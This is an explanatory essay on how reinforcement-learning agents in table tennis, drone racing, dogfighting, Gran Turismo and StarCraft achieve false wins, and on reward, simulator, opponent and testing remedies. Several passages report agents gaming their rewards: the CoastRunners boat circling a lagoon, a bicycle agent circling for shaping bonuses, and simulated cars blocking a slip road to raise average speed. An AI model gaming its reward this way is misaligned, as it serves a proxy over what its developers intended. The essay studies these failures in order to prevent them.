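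There is little sign of adaptation in either direction. Shiomi did slightly worse in her second session, three weeks after her first, so she evidently hadn't found a reliable way to win. But Sony may have changed the robot in between, and one returning player is weak evidence. Hirano said she could usually spot a human opponent's weaknesses and guess what they were expecting, but couldn't do this against a robot. Professionals would probably learn more after several matches and a chance to study recordings. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) suggests that Ace might eventually beat the top-ranked man, but that the best players' adaptability could prevent this.

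Sony, by contrast, had plenty of time to adapt. It added shots from the April 2025 matches and later sessions against professionals to Ace's training, and used real match data to correct all three of its physics models (ball flight, table contact and racket contact). It also enlarged the neural networks, fitted stronger motors and made the cameras respond faster. Together, these changes turned a robot that lost both of its professional matches in April 2025 into one that beat seven professionals a year later. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from better physics and how much from practice against professional shots. To find out, Sony would have to put the old policy in the new robot, or the new policy in the old one, and play the same opponents again.

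### Swift, a racing drone

Drone racing tests an agent's handling of physics more directly because opponents matter less. Pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on their drone and steer through a series of gates as fast as possible. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built an autonomous drone called Swift that had to estimate its position and speed from onboard sensors instead of getting them from a simulator or cameras around the track.

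Swift raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich. The pilots had a week to practise on the track, according to Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*. Digital Trends' *AI drone beats pro drone racers at their own game* reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. A 60% win rate in 25 races is consistent with a true rate between about 39% and 79%, so the result is stronger evidence that Swift could compete with champions than that it was clearly the best pilot.

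Kaufmann and colleagues used data from real flights to build residual models of both the drone's motion and the errors in its perception. A residual model predicts the difference between the simulator's prediction and what actually happens. Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will leave a turn at 20 metres per second, but recorded flights show 19. The residual model learns to subtract about 1 metre per second in that situation, and the policy then trains in the corrected simulator.

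Real data can keep training from rewarding a tactic that works only because the simulated drone turns better than the real one. But the residual model's corrections are reliable only in conditions the recorded flights covered, and a policy that flies faster or closer to the gates may go outside them.

One such limit was that the drone couldn't cope with conditions unlike those in training, such as a room that was too bright, according to a Japanese translation of the University of Zurich's announcement published by the Japanese government agency NEDO (2024). The drone lost the reliable position estimate that its policy needed, so the weakness had nothing to do with a human opponent or the policy's racing tactics.

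Swift's wins are strong evidence that a tactic learned in simulation can work in reality if the developers correct the simulator with real data and race in similar conditions. They show much less about how an agent handles opponents who adapt. Dürr and colleagues describe the setting as mostly unaffected by what the human pilots do. A champion can fly faster after a week's practice but can't easily force Swift into an unfamiliar position, whereas a table-tennis player can do this to an opponent with an unexpected serve.

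### AI software in a real F-16

The X-62A flights come closest to repeating the AlphaDogfight Trials in the air. The X-62A is an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. Under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, developers first loaded AI agents into the aircraft in December 2022 (DARPA, *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16.

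The teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place. This number is not a reliable measure of how far the simulator was from reality, because code can also change for other reasons, including new features and safety checks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the teams learned to update the AI software quickly and sometimes loaded new versions while the aircraft was in flight.

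Officials said they needed such flights to check the simulator, and one told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it was critical to fly agents after training them in simulation and measure the difference between the two. DARPA's Ryan Hefron had acknowledged that some differences appeared, but officials did not say publicly how large they were or whether they changed the agents' tactics. The laboratory's teams could revise an agent using flight data and fly it again within hours, but a developer who revises an agent after every flight can't claim that the original policy transferred unchanged.

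Even less information is public about the dogfights. Hefron and Colonel James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense News that the X-62A had performed well but declined to say how often it beat the crewed F-16. Hefron said the purpose was to show that they could test such agents safely. The flights are therefore evidence that AI software can control a fighter at close quarters with another aircraft, but without the results, they are not evidence that it can or cannot win.

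Safety requirements may also have affected the tactics. Falco's usual opening in 2020 was a head-on attack that sometimes took it within 100 feet of a collision. If the X-62A observed the 500-foot limit that American pilots follow in practice fights, no agent could have flown that attack at such close range. The flights would then have been a poor test of the manoeuvre that critics most wanted tested.

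The programme's later work also focused on safety. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes flights in September 2024 that tested software for keeping the X-62A within set limits. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately pushed against those limits, and the software passed all 14 planned tests. Such software would let developers try riskier agents, but the flights did not test an AI pilot's tactics.

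An agent flying the X-62A also had some of the advantages it had in the simulator. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, states that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors and that its tests do not include uncooperative opponents. The agent may therefore know its opponent's position more accurately than radar or cameras would allow. The pilot of the crewed F-16 could react to the agent during a fight but wasn't an enemy trying to deceive it or deny it information. The flights therefore tested the simulated flight physics much more thoroughly than the interface or the opponents.

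Later aircraft may allow a harder test. DARPA has since announced an AI-controlled flight of an ordinary F-16 under the VENOM project, which automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software. An agent that had to find its opponent with those sensors would not have the perfect information that Falco received in 2020.

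## Designing rewards, simulators and opponents for realistic strategy

Developers can try to prevent false wins during training instead of only looking for them afterwards. Most methods change just one of the reward, the simulator, the interface or the opponents. Repairing one usually doesn't improve the others, and several methods make the agent too cautious.

### Whose losses the reward counts

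Suppose an agent can either attack its opponent head-on or break off. In this invented example, the attack destroys the opponent with probability 0.6 and gets the agent destroyed with probability 0.4, while breaking off scores 0. If a kill counts +1 and a loss −1, the attack is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2

so training will favour it. If losing one's own aircraft costs c instead of 1, the attack is worth 0.6 − 0.4c. At a cost of 3 that comes to −0.6, and the agent should break off. The break-even cost is 1.5.

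The aircraft, the gun and the opponent are the same in both cases, so whether the attack is "realistic" depends partly on whose losses count and how much. For a fighter with a pilot inside, even c = 3 may be far too low. For an uncrewed aircraft worth a tenth of its target, c might be 0.1. The attack would then be worth 0.56, and it would still be worth making if it succeeded only one time in ten. A pilot who considers head-on attacks reckless and a commander with many cheap drones who favors them could therefore both be right.

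A higher penalty does not correct the simulator. If the real gun succeeds 30% of the time instead of 60%, the attack is worth −0.4 even with a penalty of 1. An agent trained with a penalty of 3 would break off at either success rate, which is safe, but its developers wouldn't have found the error. It would also refuse every attack with less than a 75% chance of success, including some that its owner would want it to make.

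Penalties like these can also mean that the game is no longer zero-sum, as when each side gains 1 for a kill and loses 3 for its own aircraft. The usual definition of exploitability then no longer applies. Two cautious agents that train together might both learn to break off the fight every time, so neither would have practised against an opponent that keeps attacking.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

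Reward shaping adds bonuses that can change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which bonuses leave the best policy unchanged.

In the course slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can score more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their bicycle agent circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

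The remedy is to charge for the way back. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that is higher in more promising states. For a move from s to s′, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1 and a potential that rises by 3 per step towards the goal, a step forward adds 3 and a step back removes 3, so going in a circle adds nothing. Over a whole episode the bonuses cancel except at the two ends. If the potential is zero at the end, they add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The policy doesn't choose its starting state, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

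These bonuses speed up learning because the agent gets useful feedback at every step. The ideal potential would be the most reward that any policy can still earn from each state. With that potential, the agent could find the best action by comparing immediate rewards. Designers don't know those values, but a rough estimate can help. For example, in a grid where moves succeed 80% of the time, they can divide the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for several learning algorithms the bonus has the same effect as better initial estimates of each action's value, so the agent's goal stays the same.

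The guarantee also preserves exploits. The boat in CoastRunners earned more by circling a lagoon than by finishing the race. A potential based on progress along the course would not have stopped it, because a circling boat keeps returning to the same potential. Lockheed's engineers rewarded their dogfighting agent for holding a good position, but those rewards did not have the safe form. Rewriting them in that form would have removed any side effects of the bonuses, but it would not have fixed the simulated gun, which worked like a laser.

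### Gran Turismo Sophy and racing etiquette

Some goals are hard to express as a reward. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent that had to beat expert players without driving unfairly. It trained in the same PlayStation game in which it later raced people, so there was no gap between simulator and contest. Its difficulties came from the reward and the opponents.

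The basic reward was the distance covered along the track, minus penalties for leaving the course, hitting walls and sliding the tyres. Within a day or two, the agent was faster than 95% of the human players in the comparison data. But it learned to follow fast cars instead of overtaking them, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. The team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. The penalty kept the agent from repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car for points.

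Etiquette was harder to reward because racing rules allow some contact and human stewards decide who was to blame. The game reported when cars touched but not whose fault it was. Wurman and colleagues tried to write penalties that assigned blame, but as they made these more precise, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The team finally penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, with an extra penalty for hitting a car from behind. On the fastest track, Sarthe, a larger penalty for all collisions made the agent very timid, so the team added a separate penalty there for particular kinds of unsporting contact, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

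#### Opponents that drive differently

Self-play prepared the agent badly for racing against people. A human driver may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would before a difficult corner. An agent that has raced only its own copies hasn't encountered this in training, so it hits the car in front and gets a penalty. The team therefore added agents from earlier experiments and the game's slower built-in drivers as opponents. The mixture mattered because an agent trained only against the built-in drivers was too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

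The agent can also practise some skills only when an opponent happens to drive in a certain way. To overtake using another car's slipstream, the agent has to be close behind that car on a long straight, which may not happen once in a whole race. If the car ahead always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person could block it by driving there. With help from a retired competitive player, the team picked out a few such situations on each track and started many training episodes in them, using scripted opponents that kept to chosen lines.

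#### The loss and the rematch

In July 2021, Sophy won all three time trials against top players, but four copies of it lost a team event to four of the world's best drivers, 86–70. Sophy's developers then changed the training, enlarged the neural network, slightly adjusted the inputs and rewards, and improved the mix of opponents. In October, Sophy won the rematch 104–52.

The team made these changes together, so we can't tell from the two scores which ones mattered. Its separate experiments suggest that the collision penalties, the varied opponents and the special training situations all helped. Sophy's cars still received two penalties for excessive contact in the last October race, while the human team received one.

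Sophy also overtook at the first chance on a straight, sometimes leaving its opponent enough road to pass it back. Wurman and colleagues treat this as a lack of strategy, but the passing bonus may have contributed. They used a discount factor of 0.9896, and the agent acted ten times a second, so the penalty for losing a position five seconds after gaining it was discounted to about 59% of the reward for gaining it. With a potential-based bonus, the reward and penalty would have cancelled exactly, because the bonus formula includes the discount.

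### Noise, delay and varied physics

An agent with an interface advantage should get worse information or slower controls. The simplest change is to add errors to its observations. In the dogfights that Pope and colleagues describe, the gun's firing cone had a radius of about 31 feet at a distance of 1,750 feet. If the agent's estimate of the opponent's position were 50 feet off to one side, the agent could aim perfectly at that estimate and still miss.

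How the errors change over time matters as well as their size. If the simulator draws a new, independent error 50 times a second, an agent with a memory can average a second's readings and reduce the error about sevenfold, at least for a target that moves predictably. A real sensor may be wrong in the same direction for several seconds, and then averaging doesn't help. Unrealistic noise can therefore leave the agent with most of its interface advantage.

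Reaction delay is easier to test. Sophy reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds, while a common estimate for professional athletes is 200 to 250. Wurman and colleagues retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions still lapped one track faster than any person, so fast reactions don't explain its lap times. The team tested this only with the agent alone on a track it had a map of, and delay might matter more when another driver does something unexpected.

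Limiting an agent's speed can improve its strategy. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar got worse when DeepMind either lowered or raised its limit on actions per minute. The paper suggests that the higher limit hurt because a faster agent spends more of its training refining its control of individual units and less learning different strategies.

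#### Training for the average or the worst case

Domain randomisation varies the simulator itself. Each training episode uses different settings for friction, mass, sensor delay or whatever else the designer is unsure about, and the agent learns the policy with the best average result. Robust optimisation instead looks for the policy whose result under the worst settings is as good as possible:

- Domain randomisation: maximise the average of J_m(π) over the models m
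- Robust optimisation: maximise the smallest J_m(π) among the models m

Here J_m(π) is the value of policy π in model m. The earlier example of the head-on attack, with a penalty of 1 for a loss, shows the difference. Suppose the designer thinks the real gun could give the attack a success rate of 80%, 60% or 30%.

| Policy | 80% gun | 60% gun | 30% gun | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
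| Always attack | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 | +0.13 | −0.4 |
| Always break off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack unless the gun is the 30% one | +0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.27 | 0 |

If the agent can't tell which gun it has, it learns to attack under domain randomisation and to break off under robust optimisation. The third policy is at least as good on both measures, but to follow it the agent must recognise the gun, for example by remembering how its earlier shots went. Agents with a memory can therefore gain more from varied training than agents that see only the current state.

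If the real contest matches one of the models, the worst-case result is a floor on how the policy will do there, which an average doesn't provide. But a single implausible model can decide the policy and make it cautious. If the designer replaced the 30% gun with one that never worked, an agent that couldn't tell the guns apart would not attack, even though attacking would be the better choice with either of the other two. Robust training also takes more computing, because the search for the worst model has to continue as the policy changes.

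Both methods cover only what the designer thinks to vary. All three guns in the example could wrongly hit moving targets without leading them, and varying their success rates would not teach the agent to aim ahead. Sony's table-tennis serves failed on the real robot for a similar reason until its engineers varied the toss. Measurements let a designer vary the physics around a realistic value instead of a guess. The developers of the racing drone Swift, for example, corrected their simulator with flight data. None of this keeps an agent from overfitting to its opponents or fixes a wrong reward.

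### Leagues and exploiters

Mixing a few random opponents into self-play can prevent a crude collapse, but a strong agent needs opponents that search for its weaknesses. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents, the ones DeepMind wanted to keep, played against themselves and everyone else in the league, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
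- Main exploiters played only the current main agents and looked for ways to beat them.
- League exploiters looked for weaknesses that the whole league shared.

DeepMind regularly reset the exploiters to an agent that imitated human players, so that they would look for new weaknesses. An exploiter only had to find a strategy that worked, not be a good all-round player. The main agents then met that strategy in training and had to learn to beat it.

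DeepMind tested the parts of this design in smaller experiments on one map, with both sides playing the same race. Main agents that trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540 against a fixed set of test agents. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. If Elo's assumptions held, main agents trained with both kinds of exploiter would beat those trained with neither about 84% of the time.

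Another experiment, without exploiters, compared ways of choosing opponents. The last column shows how much an agent forgets, measured by its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | about 70% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | about 70% |
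| Half current self, half harder past versions | 1,540 | about 70% |

Plain self-play achieved almost as high a rating as the mixture, but its agents lost the ability to beat some of their earlier versions, which the rating alone would not have revealed. In the full league, the main agents also improved over time against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies and were not used in training. This improvement is better evidence against opponent overfitting than results within the league, although the test agents did not adapt.

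#### The cost of a league

AlphaStar's league trained 12 agents at once, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors for 44 days, and accumulated almost 900 different players. Few developers can afford this. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to use the same method while generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learning from them at 1/30. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues point out in *Minimax Exploiter* (2024) that even a few weeks of training is impractical for a game studio, where the rules may change daily.

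One way to save computing is to make the exploiters more effective. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives each exploiter a particular goal and reports that they find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's exploiters did. Bairamian and colleagues reward an exploiter for reaching positions that its victim rates as bad for itself. Their exploiters learned faster than ordinary ones in noughts and crosses, Connect 4 and a boxing game.

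This reward isn't potential-based, because it rewards a good position without subtracting the value of the previous one. The developers acknowledge that it may change which policy is best. That matters less for an exploiter than for a main agent, since anyone can check whether the exploiter actually wins. A bigger concern is that the victim's evaluation may be wrong in the positions where the victim is weakest. KataGo evaluated its position as winning until just before it lost its ring of stones, so an exploiter trained mainly on KataGo's evaluation would have received little reward for continuing to build the ring.

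#### Response oracles

Policy-space response oracles, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in the study in which they swapped laser-tag partners, make the search more systematic. The method keeps a pool of policies, plays them all against one another, and uses the results to compute an equilibrium mixture of the pool. It then trains a new policy to beat that mixture, adds that policy to the pool, and repeats the process.

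In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that contains only "always rock" gains its best response, "always paper". The equilibrium of those two is to play only paper, so the next best response is "always scissors". With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No policy can beat that mixture, so the search stops, whereas plain self-play would have gone back to rock.

In a large game, the method isn't guaranteed to end this way. Each step requires a new round of training, which may fail to find the best response, and a pool of 100 policies has 4,950 pairings to play. Like a league, the method runs inside one simulator, so the new policies will learn to use any glitch that wins there.

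### Staying close to human play

Agents trained in a league can still settle on habits that people don't share, and one remedy is to keep them close to human play. DeepMind started AlphaStar from an imitation of human games, then penalised it during reinforcement learning whenever its action probabilities moved away from that imitation. In the smaller experiments, an agent that learned without human data reached a rating of 149. Starting from the imitation raised the rating to 1,020, adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and rewarding the agent for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. These gains reflect more than protection against overfitting, because the human data also helped AlphaStar find complicated strategies that it would hardly ever have discovered by chance.

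Researchers at Meta developed a related method, piKL, for the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for control of Europe and often need one another's cooperation. An agent that has trained only with its own copies may expect conventions that human players don't follow. piKL starts from τ(a), the probability that an imitation of human players gives to action a. It then chooses each action with probability

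π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value and λ controls how closely the agent follows people. Suppose human pilots make the head-on attack 10% of the time and otherwise break off, and the attack is worth +0.2. With λ = 1 the agent attacks 12% of the time, with λ = 0.1 it attacks 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it practically always attacks.

In 2022, Meta's researchers entered two agents trained with a version of piKL in a 200-game Diplomacy tournament with 62 people, in which players could not exchange messages. Both agents had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. This is good evidence that an agent can stay close to human play and still be very strong. The tournament was not a test of simulator exploits, because a computer can reproduce Diplomacy's rules exactly.

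#### Penalising unfamiliar situations

The same idea can protect against a wrong reward. After its boat learned to circle the lagoon, OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, since most people would try to finish the race. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a version with a mathematical guarantee. It starts from a trusted policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a stated reward that correlates with the intended one in the situations the policy usually encounters.

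In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short journeys, and the reward is average speed. The two are correlated in normal traffic, but the trained cars learned to block a slip road, which let the motorway traffic flow freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal traffic didn't reveal the problem.

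Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's visits to states and actions depart from those of the trusted policy:

J(π, stated reward) − λ√χ²

The quantity χ² compares the two sets of visits, and λ equals σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation and σ is the standard deviation of the stated reward under the trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and r is 0.9. The penalty is about 0.04σ for an agent that spends 2% of its time there and about 2.1σ for one that spends half its time there. If an agent's stated reward exceeds the trusted policy's by more than the penalty, its intended reward must also be higher than the trusted policy's.

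The table gives the intended reward in three of their simulations, where higher is better. Scores for traffic and blood glucose are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Stated reward, no penalty | Stated reward with penalty | Trained on intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

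The penalty prevented reward hacking in all three tasks, but in pandemic control it also prevented most of the possible improvement. These results use the penalty strength that worked best in each task. A developer who can't measure the intended reward would have to choose a strength without knowing which works best.

Penalising unusual actions, as AlphaStar's training did, was less effective here. In the blood-glucose task it did no better than the trusted policy. Giving slightly less insulin at each step changes each action only a little, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A dogfight also consists of thousands of small commands, so a penalty on actions alone might allow similar drift.

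In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) argue that this guarantee is weak if the true reward is the worst one that still fits the correlation. They train for that worst case and report better worst-case results across several environments. Their method considers different possible rewards but keeps the physics fixed. The worst possible reward has no lower limit in situations that the trusted policy never visits, so the method can't recommend a wholly new tactic.

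In dogfighting, a penalty for departing from pilots' recorded flights would have discouraged Falco's close head-on attacks, whether they were a simulator artefact or a good idea. A similar penalty based on human Go games would have discouraged AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol. Such penalties can help keep an agent away from untested tactics, but they can't show which of those tactics would work.

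### A test protocol

No remedy addresses every kind of false win, so developers also need tests that can distinguish between the kinds. The tests below apply to a frozen agent, and each can miss something.

| Test | What to report | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the intended result separately | Own losses, damage and broken rules beside the win rate | Errors in the simulator |
| Change one simulator feature at a time | Win rate before and after, and again after retraining | Flaws that nobody thought to change |
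| Equalise the interface | Each side's information, delay and precision | Differences that nobody measured |
| Use unseen opponents | The result against each one, not only the average | Weaknesses that none of them attack |
| Train a best response | Its win rate, computing budget and access to the agent | Weaknesses that a longer search would find |
| Let people play repeatedly | Results in the order of play | Weaknesses that take still longer to find |

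For an agent like Falco, the second test might start with the gun. Testers would play 1,000 fights with the original gun and 1,000 with one that requires aiming ahead of the target, using the same starting positions. If the win rate fell from 90% to 80%, that many fights could measure the drop to within about 3 percentage points. They would then restore the gun and change another feature. Finally, they should make all the changes together, because an agent may cope with noise or delay alone but not with both. If it fails, they should retrain it under the new conditions and test it again.

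To equalise the interface, testers should give the agent and the human player the same information. Because people need time to read a display, testers should also delay the agent and limit its precision until both sides perform similarly on simple tasks such as tracking a moving point. The interface can give each side different advantages. Sophy could see cars behind it as clearly as those in front, but it acted only ten times a second, while expert players' wheels and pedals sent 60 updates a second.

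Unseen opponents should come from other developers or separate training runs, and some should use strategies the agent did not face in training. The agent's developers must not then train on these opponents and report the same test again.

#### Reporting the search for a best response

A statement that no opponent could beat the agent means little unless readers know what resources the opponent had. Testers should report the opponent's computing as a share of the agent's, the number of training runs, whether the opponent could query the agent's network, and how its win rate changed with training. "No wins after using 5% of the agent's computing" is a useful result, but testers should try more than one search method before reporting it.

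An agent that continues to learn after release needs a different test, such as Shen and How's, in which the agent adapts to one hostile opponent while a second learns to exploit it. On their adaptation scale, an agent trained only on the earlier, varied opponents scores 0, and one trained directly against the first hostile opponent scores 1. Their scale for robustness against the second opponent reverses these two scores. In one simulated robot, an agent that adapted freely scored 0.67 for adaptation but −0.92 for robustness. When they kept its model of the opponent close to the varied opponents, it scored 0.50 for adaptation and 1.01 for robustness. A test against the first opponent alone would have favoured the freely adapting agent, which was far easier to exploit.

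#### Giving people time to learn

The final test is to give skilled people the frozen agent, recordings of its games and a reason to beat it, such as a prize for repeated wins. Anonymous matches like AlphaStar's don't serve this purpose. Testers should decide the number of games in advance and report early and late games separately, because a player might lose 20 games and then win 10 in a row, and a pooled win rate wouldn't show that change.

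Testers can also get evidence from people who learn from the agent. Valerio Gallo, one of the drivers who lost a time trial to Sophy, had seen the line it took around the track, and he later improved his best lap from 114.466 seconds to 114.181, slightly faster than Sophy's time in their match. He is only one driver, and practice alone might explain the gain. But if people can copy an agent's tactic through human controls and win with it, the tactic can't depend on the agent's interface. If they can also win with it in the real contest, it can't depend on the simulator either.
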